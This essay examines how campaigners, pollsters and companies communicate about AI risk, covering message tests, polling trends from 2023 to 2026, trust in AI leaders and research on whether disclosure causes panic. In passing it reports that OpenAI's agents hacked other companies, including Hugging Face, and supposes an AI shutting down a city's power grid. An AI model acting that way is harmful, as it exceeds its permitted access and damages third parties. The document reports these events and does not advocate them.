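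Trippenbach and colleagues attribute their ranking to people responding to tangible risks from their own lives. This fits the results for messages about jobs and children, but Americans encounter inequality and mental illness far more often than weapons of mass destruction, and messages about weapons did better than messages about either. They suggest that worries about global security raised the weapons scores. If so, people can also respond to a catastrophe that most of them have never experienced when the news makes it seem possible.

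Three messages are also a small sample of a whole theme. One message about mental health, in the voice of someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled the theme's average well below zero. Without it, the average was zero. A better message about extinction might likewise have raised that theme's average. The themes can also overlap. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes parents who fear that AI could end humanity before their children grow up. A message about that fear would concern both children and extinction, and its score would be hard to predict from the results for each theme.

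Respondents only said what they thought would make them act, and focus groups gave a reason to doubt that the winning theme, jobs, would lead to political action. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone with this view might truthfully pick the jobs message as the most motivating and then enrol in a course instead of writing to a politician.

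The team's employers also have an interest in the subject. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, Jai Bhambra for the campaign agency Blue State, and Rowan Emslie for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Three months before the test, Seismic had argued that AI was becoming a public issue through its effects on families, relationships and work. These interests don't make the counts wrong, but the team wrote the messages as well as scoring them, and people who expect a theme to fail can easily write weaker messages for it without meaning to.

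The Clearer Thinking study found little evidence that vivid descriptions improve a warning. Half the participants read a one-sentence definition of each concern, while the others also read a longer description with examples. For superintelligence, the longer text described a billion coordinated AIs and a possible end to all life on earth. Across all 16 concerns, the average rating was 0.14 points higher on the five-point scale among those who read the longer texts, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference could still be larger for an unfamiliar concern such as superintelligence.

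### The case for plain warnings

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tells people directly that superintelligence would kill everyone. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) argued that many organisations already offer a diluted version of this warning, although many of their staff privately agree with MIRI. It also said that audiences are tired of political manoeuvring and notice when someone is manipulating them. Its most important reason was that it wants the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide, and it doubts that anyone would take such a large step without understanding the full danger.

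Soares developed the argument in a 2025 post, MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He recalled a dinner where he had urged people worried about AI to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest thing any of them said was that AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he worried more that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years.

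Soares also cited the response to advance copies of the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised the book strongly, one gave qualified support and one had no time. Soares acknowledged that his evidence was partly filtered. Few of the celebrities he emailed without an introduction replied, most elected officials declined to comment, and no member of Congress who had praised the book in private would endorse it publicly. The replies show that some experienced officials will take a blunt warning seriously, but readers who disliked the book had little reason to send a comment for its cover.

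Soares also described disagreeing with a friend who had helped draft SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill. Soares had advised the drafters to say much more explicitly that AI could cause extinction. His friend thought the bill's failure proved this advice wrong, since a slightly milder bill might have become law. Soares thought it had failed partly because politicians took it for ordinary regulation of a growing industry. This didn't surprise him, because the bill mainly required annual safety reports, which was an odd response to a danger that could kill everyone. He admitted that they could both interpret the same events as support for their own views.

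These reports don't directly contradict the message test. Soares's readers had a whole book, and MIRI mainly targets officials and experts, whereas the test's respondents were members of the public who read very short messages. An argument that persuades an official in conversation may fail in a short message to the public. The two strategies do conflict when the audience is the general public, whom MIRI also wants to reach because elected politicians want to please their constituents.

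Their disagreement about messages is partly about policy. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger over, for example, suicides linked to chatbots will lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability for developers. Officials could later use the same rules and institutions against catastrophic risks. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy, but acknowledge that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. Concern about children could be enough to bring about testing and audits, but it is much less likely to persuade a government to stop all development of more capable models, since there are less drastic ways to protect children from chatbots.

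### Honesty about one's main reason

Another objection to leading with nearer concerns is moral. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares argues that people who fear extinction are being dishonest if they hide this and talk about job losses or water use instead. He also expects the tactic to backfire, because arguments a speaker considers secondary tend not to quite make sense, and listeners then conclude that the speaker is confused or hiding something. He adds that solutions to the other problems mostly won't prevent superintelligence, and that there may be too little time to lead people gradually from one subject to the next.

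The strength of the honesty objection depends on what the campaigner hides. Suppose she fears extinction most but asks parents to support compulsory testing of chatbots because she believes the tests would protect their children. Her claim is true, and choosing the reason most relevant to her listeners is normal in politics. But if she asks the same parents to support a limit on the computing power companies may use to train models, and tells them this is for their children's safety online, she is misleading them, because the limit would do little about existing chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues state their wider aim in their paper, but few people who receive a leaflet about jobs would read it.

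Researchers could test Soares's claim that listeners detect the tactic by showing participants a campaign group's message about children, then telling only some of them that the group's founders mainly fear extinction. If trust and support fell only slightly among those who were told, the practical part of his objection would be weak, although the moral part would remain.

### A message test after the summer's incidents

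Campaigners can also avoid choosing between present-day harms and the larger danger by mentioning both, with the present-day harms first. The research firm Engagious tested such scripts on conservative and liberal men and women in two rounds of focus groups, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. Participants turned a dial to show their reaction as they listened.

In the first round, participants supported six proposed policies, including government testing, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). This fits the view that people will support moderate regulation without being warned of extinction. However, the script failed to make catastrophe seem plausible. It relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman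 and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the hack that OpenAI had disclosed in July, whose victims included Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious reported a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants no longer dismissed the future dangers as scaremongering, and many were horrified. Several mentioned films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. These films apparently didn't stop people from taking the danger seriously, although Trippenbach and colleagues had worried that such films make it seem like entertainment. It may have helped that the new script acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction.

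The comparison is weak evidence at best. Engagious changed several parts of the script at once. For instance, it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber, which had worked poorly, with a claim that AI is dehumanizing. Its summary omits scores and the number of participants, and a lively discussion can sway a whole focus group. A survey experiment that varied only the account of the hack could isolate its effect.

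In June, before the Hugging Face hack, Jain discussed The Argument's poll with Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who worried that only a crisis would make voters care about AI. The focus groups suggest that an incident alone may not be enough. Most participants in the second round had never heard of the hack, even though OpenAI had disclosed its agents' part in it three or four weeks earlier.

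## Public opinion and trust from 2023 to 2026

In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. In September 2026, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that it could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Differences between the polls, rather than a rise in concern, probably account for at least 12 points of this 27-point gap.

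### Why 46% and 73% are not comparable

YouGov asked how concerned people were about the possibility "that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The Quinnipiac University Poll asked how concerned they were "that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can easily be somewhat concerned about a potential threat, because a threat may never lead to actual harm. People may also interpret "concerned" differently, with some answering according to how likely the outcome is and others according to how terrible it would be.

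The pollsters also reached people differently. YouGov's respondents are volunteers who fill in a form online, while Quinnipiac's interviewers phone randomly generated numbers, as Roser explains in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026). It is probably easier to avoid taking sides on a form. In March 2026 YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that "a technology" would end the human race. 41% were concerned and 45% were not, so 14% took neither side, compared with 2% in Quinnipiac's poll. Had those 14% divided like everyone else, YouGov's figure would have been 48%:

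41 / (41 + 45) = 0.48

Question order seems to matter less. In the first of its two polls in April 2023, YouGov asked about extinction just after mentioning technology leaders' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". In the second, it removed that prompt and first let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity, which 10% did. The result was 46% in both polls.

The best check is to compare responses to YouGov's own question over time. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned. Unless moderates were even more worried than liberals, the national figure was at most 61%, 12 points below Quinnipiac's in the same month. Concern as measured by YouGov's question had therefore risen by at most 15 points since April 2023, and probably by much less,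 because conservatives bring the average down.

In a US poll in July 2023, 70% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People can want governments to guard against a danger they consider remote, just as they insure houses they don't expect to burn down, so this result does not mean that fear had risen by 24 points since April.

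### The polls of September and October 2026

Several pollsters began interviewing within days of Dario Amodei's essay on pacing, which appeared on 12 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll that Public First ran for Politico, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports one by YouGov. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a poll by Reuters and Ipsos. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes one by AP-NORC, a joint research centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. Roser also cites an October poll that Ipsos ran for ABC News and the Washington Post.

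| Pollster | Interviews in 2026 | US adults | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September | 2,064 | Risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% moderate or higher |
| YouGov for CBS News | 16–18 September | 2,051 | Pace of AI development | Most want it slowed but not stopped |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 | AI's impact on society | 39% negative, 11% positive |
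| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | – | Potential threat to human survival | 73% concerned |
| Ipsos for ABC News and the Washington Post | 9–13 October | 2,545 | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 17% extremely bad, 2% extremely good |

These results are more consistent than they look. In Jain's June poll, only 27% of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, well below the 63% and 73% in the table. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could truthfully say in one poll that it is unlikely, in another that the risk is moderate, and in a third that they are somewhat concerned.

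The strongest answers are harder to interpret. In the Politico poll, 17% called the destruction of humanity "almost certain". Some may have meant it, since many Americans already expect the world to end in their lifetime, but others may have picked the strongest answer to show how much they dislike where AI is going.

A majority of Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had hacked other companies. In January, 59% of voters in a Fox News poll held this view, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). YouGov (2026) put the share of Americans at 71% in May, and AP-NORC put it at 64% in September. The three pollsters surveyed different samples, so these figures do not necessarily mean that concern rose in the spring and fell over the summer.

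### The same questions over time

Repeated questions are a safer guide. When YouGov (2023) repeated its extinction question with 1,989 adults on 20 November 2023, 43% were concerned. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives 36% for a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults with almost the same wording. YouGov (2025) reported 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June. It also included a series on whether AI's effects on society would be negative.

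Gallup and Bentley University have asked since 2023 whether AI does more harm than good (Gallup, 2026). Their most recent survey, conducted from 4 to 11 May 2026, included 3,270 adults. The Pew Research Center regularly asks whether people are more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* gives Pew's June 2025 results by party.

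| Question | Share of Americans giving this answer |
|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov's wording) | 46% (April 2023), 43% (November 2023), 36% (late 2024), 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025) |
| AI's effects on society will be negative (YouGov) | 34% (December 2024), 40% (March 2025), 41% (April 2025), 47% (June 2025) |
| AI does more harm than good (Bentley-Gallup) | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (May 2026) |
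| More concerned than excited (Pew) | About 50% (June 2025), 52% (June 2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% (August 2026), 39% (September 2026) |

Both series that go back to 2023 fell and then rose again. Fear of extinction had fallen ten points by late 2024 but was back at its November 2023 level by June 2025. The Bentley-Gallup figure had fallen by 2025 and was back to about its 2023 level in May 2026. An account that starts in 2024 or 2025 will therefore show a surge in alarm, even though there was little overall change between 2023 and those later dates.

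In 2021, about twice as many Americans told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI as said they were more excited than concerned, according to Roser. By June 2026, the ratio was more than five to one (52% to 9%). Pew slightly changed the question's wording between 2021 and 2026, from "artificial intelligence computer programs" to "artificial intelligence (AI)", but this seems unlikely to explain such a large shift.

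The Reuters/Ipsos figure for September was the highest since that series began in March 2026. Even so, the rise of three points since August could be due to chance. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll's was about the same, the margin on the difference between them is:

√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

Opinion may have stayed the same or moved by as much as seven points. The two Quinnipiac figures, from before and after the summer's incidents and warnings, differ by two points in the opposite direction. Neither series offers much evidence that these events changed Americans' general view of AI.

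Concern about AI has become more politically divided, which the averages don't show. In 2023 conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to worry about AI ending humanity, by 45% to 42%. Since then the share has risen by 19 points among liberals and fallen by one among conservatives, according to YouGov. Pew found a smaller gap opening over a single year. Between June 2025 and a year later, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 51% to 56% among Democrats and fell from 50% to 49% among Republicans.

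By late September 2026, Democrats and Republicans differed widely on some questions about AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats but 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. In Labow's account of the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. But similar shares of both parties said the government should make keeping AI under human control a high priority.

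### Opinion outside the United States

British opinion seems to have moved in the same direction. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in September 2026, after a week of warnings. In May, King's College London had already found that 41% of Britons were afraid of AI and only 24% considered it positive for humanity. Two-thirds wanted AI companies to be closely regulated even if this slowed development, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*. Even so, half of Britons use AI every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*.

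Politico's poll covered over 2,000 people each in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, France and the United States. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, puts the share who saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity at 55% to 65% across the six countries, and the share who wanted to pause work on more powerful models at 45% to 51%. An average of 12% considered humanity's destruction almost certain. The American figure was 17%, so the average for the other five countries must have been about 11%.

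The six countries differ in their politics, and most of the companies and executives in the news were American. If American politics or local news coverage were the main reason people worry about AI, concern would probably differ more between countries. But Politico asked only once, so its results cannot show whether concern rose by the same amount everywhere.

### What moved opinion

Some popular explanations for changes in opinion cite events that happened after pollsters had already measured the change. The hacking that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 can't explain why concern about extinction rose between March and June 2025, or why the Bentley-Gallup figure was eight points higher in May 2026 than a year earlier. Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to release Claude Mythos Preview came before the May survey, so it is one of many possible causes of the rise in the Bentley-Gallup figure.

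Famous warnings do not reliably raise concern in national polls either. The Center for AI Safety released its statement on extinction between YouGov's polls of April and November 2023, and concern was three points lower in November. Few people may have noticed the statement, or it may have raised concern while something else, such as people's growing familiarity with ChatGPT, lowered it. A national poll has no control group, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

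The events of late summer 2026 came too close together for polls to measure their separate effects. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly quit over the danger to humanity. Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Amodei's essay and Sam Altman's agreement followed on 12 September, and by 20 September 69% of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown. Any of these events could explain a change between the August and September polls, if there was one. Comparing people who followed the news with people who did not would not show what caused the change, because those who already worry about AI probably pay more attention to it.

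Pollsters can sometimes isolate the effect of one event if it happens while they are interviewing. Suppose a poll runs from Monday to Friday and a researcher resigns on Wednesday morning. If the pollster contacted similar people each day, Tuesday's and Thursday's respondents differ mainly in whether they could have heard the news. If concern is 40% on Tuesday and 47% on Thursday, the resignation is the likely cause, unless something else happened on Wednesday. But with 400 people a day, the margin of error on this difference is about seven points, so the poll could detect only a large effect.

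Fear for one's own job does not explain the rise in pessimism about AI in 2025. The share of people who expected AI to harm society rose by 13 points over the six months to June 2025. But YouGov found that the share of American workers worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI was 35% in both July 2023 and June 2025. The share of workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31%.

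Jobs may matter more to the rise in 2026, when people were pessimistic about the whole labour market. In March, 70% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that advances in AI would probably reduce the number of jobs. Semafor reports that nearly eight in ten respondents to the Bentley-Gallup survey expected the same over the next decade. According to Gallup, more people held this view than in past years, and attitudes towards AI had soured most among young adults. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) also reports rising concern among this age group, the one looking for first jobs. Worry about work could plausibly turn young people against AI, but people who already dislike AI may also be readier to believe that it will destroy jobs.

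People who use AI are more fearful than non-users on some questions and less fearful on others. In April 2023, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In MarketingProfs' survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, which suggests a similar pattern for knowledge. But in June 2025, 51% of weekly users expected AI to have a positive effect on society, while 27% expected a negative one. In March 2026, 62% of people who had seen others use AI but had never used it themselves expected its effects to be entirely or mostly negative (YouGov, 2026).

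These findings are compatible. Someone who uses AI every day may find it helpful now but, because it is so capable, worry about what later systems will do. Age may also explain part of the pattern from 2023. Adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned about AI ending humanity (60% against 30%), and young people tend to use AI more. More Americans now use AI, but attitudes have become more negative, so greater use has not been enough to improve public opinion.

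Partisan politics fits the recent figures better than any of these explanations. If people had simply responded to the evidence from incidents and arguments, conservatives should have become more worried too, but their concern about extinction has barely changed since 2023. Since then, Donald Trump has returned to the presidency and become a prominent supporter of rapid AI development. Many liberals may have grown more wary of AI because he promotes it, while conservatives heard him dismiss the danger. But liberals and conservatives also read different news, and YouGov's two polls are more than three years apart, so the figures don't show that Trump caused the divergence.

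Even good polls may give little warning of how people would react to a serious AI accident. In a discussion published by The Argument in June, Jain compared AI to abortion. Polls showed that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but the extent to which it would hurt the Republicans was not clear until it happened. People who answer a question about AI threatening human survival are similarly guessing how they feel about something they have not experienced.

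### Trust in the people who give the warnings

Most Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which gave many of the warnings of 2026. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% of Americans trusted these leaders "not at all", 29% "not so much", 21% somewhat and 3% a lot. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, which covered businesses that use AI rather than the companies that build it, 27% of respondents trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

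About half of the Americans in Politico's poll nevertheless said that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, while 26% said that the warnings are marketing meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, concludes that the public largely accepts what AI leaders are saying. The answers don't establish this, because respondents may think the leaders are sincere but mistaken. The question also presents sincerity and marketing as alternatives, although an executive may believe that the technology is dangerous and also notice that saying so makes it sound impressive.

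Distrust of the leaders clearly does not stop people from worrying about the danger. Of every 100 people in Quinnipiac's poll, 73 were concerned about human survival and 74 had little or no trust in AI leaders. Even if all 26 of the others were among the concerned, at least 47 people must have been both concerned and distrustful:

73 + 74 − 100 = 47

The true overlap is probably larger, but people who distrust the companies didn't necessarily get their concern from what the companies said. They may have listened to independent scientists, or formed their view from films, or they may think that companies they distrust shouldn't be building something so powerful.

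### Costly admission or promotion

A company that says its product could kill people may lose customers and invite regulation. A listener might therefore reason that the company would not say this unless it believed it, much as courts give some weight to a statement that harms the person who makes it. By this reasoning, a developer's warning is better evidence than the same warning from someone with nothing to lose.

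Critics reply that the companies have more to gain than to lose. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes several possible benefits. The companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and needed fresh capital, so appearing to be cautious market leaders helped them. Experts and former government evaluators told the AP that the companies also seemed to want to win public favour and set the terms of their own safety rules. David Sacks, the presidential adviser who had called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, blamed calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China.

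Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the AP that talk of extinction distracts from existing dangers, such as the use of AI in war. Her claim is a version of the distraction hypothesis, which remains untested for news coverage and legislation. A company could benefit from such a distraction even if its executives believe their warnings.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is seriously dangerous, and then its developer issues a warning. How much she should revise that estimate depends on how likely she thinks the developer would be to issue a warning if the model were seriously dangerous, and how likely if it were not.

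| Listener's view of the company | Chance of a warning if the model is dangerous | Chance of a warning if it is not | Her estimate of the danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings are costly | 60% | 10% | 72% |
| Warnings are good promotion | 60% | 50% | 34% |

The first result comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.72

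If she thinks the company would often give the warning anyway, she should hardly change her estimate, but she has no reason to lower it below 30%. Sceptics who dismiss the danger because companies profit from talking about it therefore need a separate argument.

The companies reject the charge. An Anthropic spokesperson told the AP that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, and that people want to know AI is "being developed safely".

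Anthropic's reply is a good answer to the suspicion that it invented its concern in time for a share sale. It is a poor answer to the charge that its warnings are a strategy to win favourable rules, because a company can want such rules for years. OpenAI's reply is stronger in principle because a pause, unlike a speech, costs money. How much it proves depends on how long the pause lasts and whether the company could have safely continued without pausing.

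Coxon also gave up his job to deliver his warning. He called for a pause in development, and the AP suggests this may not be quite what the companies wanted. They still used his post to highlight their own safety work. A listener could reasonably find Coxon more credible than his former employer, although someone who resigns in public may also gain attention or influence.

To measure how much the speaker matters, researchers would need to attribute the same warning to different people. YouGov's 2023 test of different wordings for a pause comes close, because only some versions cited technology leaders. In the Engagious focus groups, executives' names seemed to influence liberals more than conservatives. But neither study separates the effect of the speaker from the effect of the message.

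A proper experiment would show readers the same paragraph about extinction, attributed to an AI company's chief executive, a university scientist, an employee who had resigned, or nobody. Half the readers of the executive's version would also learn that the company was about to sell shares. All readers would rate the speaker's honesty and the size of the danger separately. If learning about the share sale lowered ratings of the executive's honesty but not estimates of the danger, that would help explain how so many people can be both distrustful and concerned.

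### Slower, but not stopped

Most Americans want AI companies to slow down, and fewer want them to stop. In Quinnipiac's poll, which offered four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% called a slowdown a good thing and 13% a bad thing. CBS News reports that most Americans want to slow development but not stop it, and that they are optimistic about what AI could do for science.

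Politico's poll, which seems to show more support for stopping, described only two positions, with 48% in favour of a pause and 31% in favour of continuing. People who wanted a slower pace had to choose whichever seemed closer, and some evidently chose the pause. The poll also tied the pause to the claim that AI is already "good enough", which appeals to people who are simply content with the tools they have.

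People can want a slowdown while distrusting those who recommend it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 77% wanted to slow or stop development, so at least 24% of respondents must have wanted this while also worrying about human survival and distrusting AI leaders. Distrust may even strengthen the case for limits, because people who doubt AI leaders' motives for warning of danger are still unlikely to want them to move faster.

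In one poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Standards that address only autonomous agents would therefore leave out the human misuse that worried more respondents.

Most respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to have a major role in setting safety standards, but Americans have little confidence in the politicians who would oversee this work. In AP-NORC's poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, and those who preferred one party were almost evenly split. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. It quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who expects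 self-driving trucks to take his job, as saying "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

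## Whether disclosure causes panic

People who warn that disclosure would cause panic expect that large numbers of people would flee, riot or become unable to function if they learned that superintelligence was near or that AI gravely endangered everyone. In the polls of September 2026, most Americans were already concerned about human survival, and ordinary life went on. But most of them had probably encountered the idea gradually, through years of news and films, and a sudden official announcement might have a stronger effect.

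### What counts as panic

Quarantelli (2001), in *The Sociology of Panic*, distinguishes two meanings of "panic." The older one is extreme and groundless fear. The other is flight in which people set aside even the strongest social norms, as when parents save themselves and abandon their young children. Large-scale flight would disrupt a city, while fear may be noticeable only to the person who feels it. Fear of a danger that many experts take seriously is also hardly groundless.

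Several other responses are easily mistaken for panic. Suppose a government announces that a laboratory is a year away from superintelligence. Within a week, one man has joined a march, his sister has sold her shares, and their neighbour has stopped reading the news and going to her evening class. The marcher has made a plan and thinks that someone in power might listen. The sister may have reasoned that if other investors are about to sell, she should sell before they do. Selling for this reason can cause a crash even when each seller is behaving sensibly. The neighbour has withdrawn, which is the response closest to paralysis and the hardest to notice, because she is doing less than before.

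### Panic in disasters

Sociologists who have studied fires, floods and accidents have found very little panic. According to Quarantelli, most scholars agree that panic is rare by any definition, usually involves only a few people and ends quickly. He describes Norris Johnson's research on a nightclub fire that killed 160 people and a stampede at a rock concert that killed 11. Most of those involved felt strong emotions but cooperated with one another, and the social order did not break down.

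These findings depend partly on how panic is defined. In Quarantelli's sense, someone who runs from a burning building as fast as possible isn't panicking, as long as he doesn't trample other people or desert his family. The two death tolls also show that a crowd can be dangerous even when nearly everyone in it behaves well. Still, people who predict panic usually mean trampling and desertion, and researchers have looked for both where they seemed most likely.

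Quarantelli also describes a study of a case closer to a technological warning. A Swedish radio station broadcast a fictitious news programme about an accident at a nuclear plant, with radioactive clouds drifting over southern Sweden. Within an hour, other media were reporting widespread panic, and newspapers later wrote of people fleeing. Karl Erik Rosengren and his colleagues then surveyed the population systematically. Fewer than 10% of the audience had believed the broadcast at all, and fewer than 1% had done anything in response. The team found nobody who had fled.

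### The Martian broadcast of 1938

The best-known example of mass panic is the reaction to *The War of the Worlds*, a radio play that Orson Welles broadcast in the United States on 30 October 1938. The play presented a Martian invasion partly as news bulletins, and the next day's newspapers described a terrified nation. The psychologist Hadley Cantril made the episode famous in a 1940 book, which attributed the panic to listeners' lack of "critical ability".

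Cantril's own figures suggest a milder reaction. According to the BBC's *The Halloween myth of the War of the Worlds panic*, by the media scholar W. Joseph Campbell, Cantril estimated that six million people listened and that perhaps 1.2 million of them, or 20%, were frightened or disturbed. Quarantelli puts the share of the audience who gave the invasion any credence at only 12%. The two figures are hard to reconcile, since they imply that some listeners were frightened by what they took to be a play, but by either estimate most of the audience was not deceived.

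The audience may also have been smaller than Cantril thought. The journalism scholar Michael Socolow told WNYC Studios that a survey carried out during the programme found 98% of people listening to something else or not listening at all. If the same was true of the whole population of about 130 million, 2.6 million people heard the play, less than half of Cantril's estimate. Socolow stressed that nobody has accurate numbers.

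*When Historians Traffic in Fake News* (Pooley and Socolow, 2018) draws on recent historical research to conclude that, on a generous reading, fewer than 50 Americans were frightened enough to run outside, and some of them may have been reacting to anxious telephone calls from friends and relatives rather than to the programme. Campbell adds that newspapers claimed that thousands or even millions of people were terrified, but reported no deaths or serious injuries. Most newspapers relied on news agencies, which had generalised from scattered anecdotes. They also had a motive to exaggerate, because radio was beginning to compete with them for news and advertising.

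The fictional War of the Worlds broadcast of 1938 may have frightened more than a million people, but the mass panic attributed to it mostly did not happen. Governments therefore can't use it as good evidence for keeping a danger secret.

### Officials who fear the public

In both Sweden and the United States, anyone who relied on the press would have concluded that the public could not cope with bad news. Officials who fear public disorder may then withhold information or overreact, which sociologists call elite panic. Clarke and Chess (2008) proposed in *Elites and Panic* that people in power may fear panic, cause it or panic themselves. Their many examples include their own research on the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States.

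Officials' fear of panic can lead them to hide a danger, and hiding it can cause the reaction they feared. Suppose a health minister who fears panic tells the public that a contaminated water supply is safe. When residents see workers in protective suits at the reservoir, they have reason to think that the water is dangerous and that the minister won't tell them how dangerous. They buy all the bottled water in the shops. The minister takes this as proof that she was right to hide the danger, although an honest notice about which streets had unsafe water might have prevented the rush.

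Clarke and Chess call their own argument "evocative, not definitive", and a collection of examples cannot show how often officials panic or how many stay calm and tell the truth. Official silence is also not always a sign of panic, since an official may have a considered reason for secrecy, such as not wanting to teach criminals a method. Still, their argument is a reason to ask for evidence when someone in authority says that the public would panic. In the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, Bill de Blasio, then mayor of New York City, urged residents to go about their lives, and later said he had done so to avoid panic.

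### A slow danger with nowhere to run

Most of this research concerns sudden, local and visible emergencies. The few documented cases of flight occurred when people perceived an immediate threat to their lives in a confined space, thought they could still escape, and saw that nobody around them could help. All of these conditions can occur in a crowded nightclub with one open door, but hardly any apply to a forecast that AI may kill everyone within ten years.

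Disaster researchers have emphasised that people flee when they hope to escape. Quarantelli gives the example of people trapped in sunken submarines or collapsed coal mines, who do not panic because they see no way out. Someone who believed the worst about superintelligence might feel similarly trapped, because there would be nowhere safe to go, and so be less likely to flee.

But a fire ends within hours and a flood within weeks, after which survivors can rebuild. People might live with a warning about AI for years, with no all-clear. Studies of evacuations therefore provide little evidence about whether people would become discouraged, give up on plans or become depressed over a long period. The Swedish broadcast is the closest comparison because radiation, like the risk from AI, is invisible, but listeners could soon learn that the accident it described had not happened.

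If an AI system shut down a city's power grid, residents would face much the same problems as after a storm, so the findings on cooperation after disasters should apply fairly well.

### Experiments on telling people unwelcome facts

Public health research offers better evidence on a related worry, that people react badly to candour itself. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports preregistered experiments with more than 13,000 people in representative samples of Americans and Danes. Participants read either vague information about a vaccine or openly stated facts that were favourable or unfavourable to it.

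Openly stating a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to accept it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not raise acceptance, and it lowered trust and led more people to endorse conspiracy theories. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* goes slightly further than the published abstract, saying that vague communication lowered acceptance. Michael Bang Petersen, who led the research, called the hesitancy that candour produced "reason-based" and said that authorities could still explain to hesitant people why vaccination made sense.

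In these experiments, candour worked against the short-term goal of vaccinating as many people as possible. A developer that described its model's dangers openly might similarly lose customers while gaining trust. Neither reaction is panic, because people who become more cautious after learning of a drawback have understood what they read.

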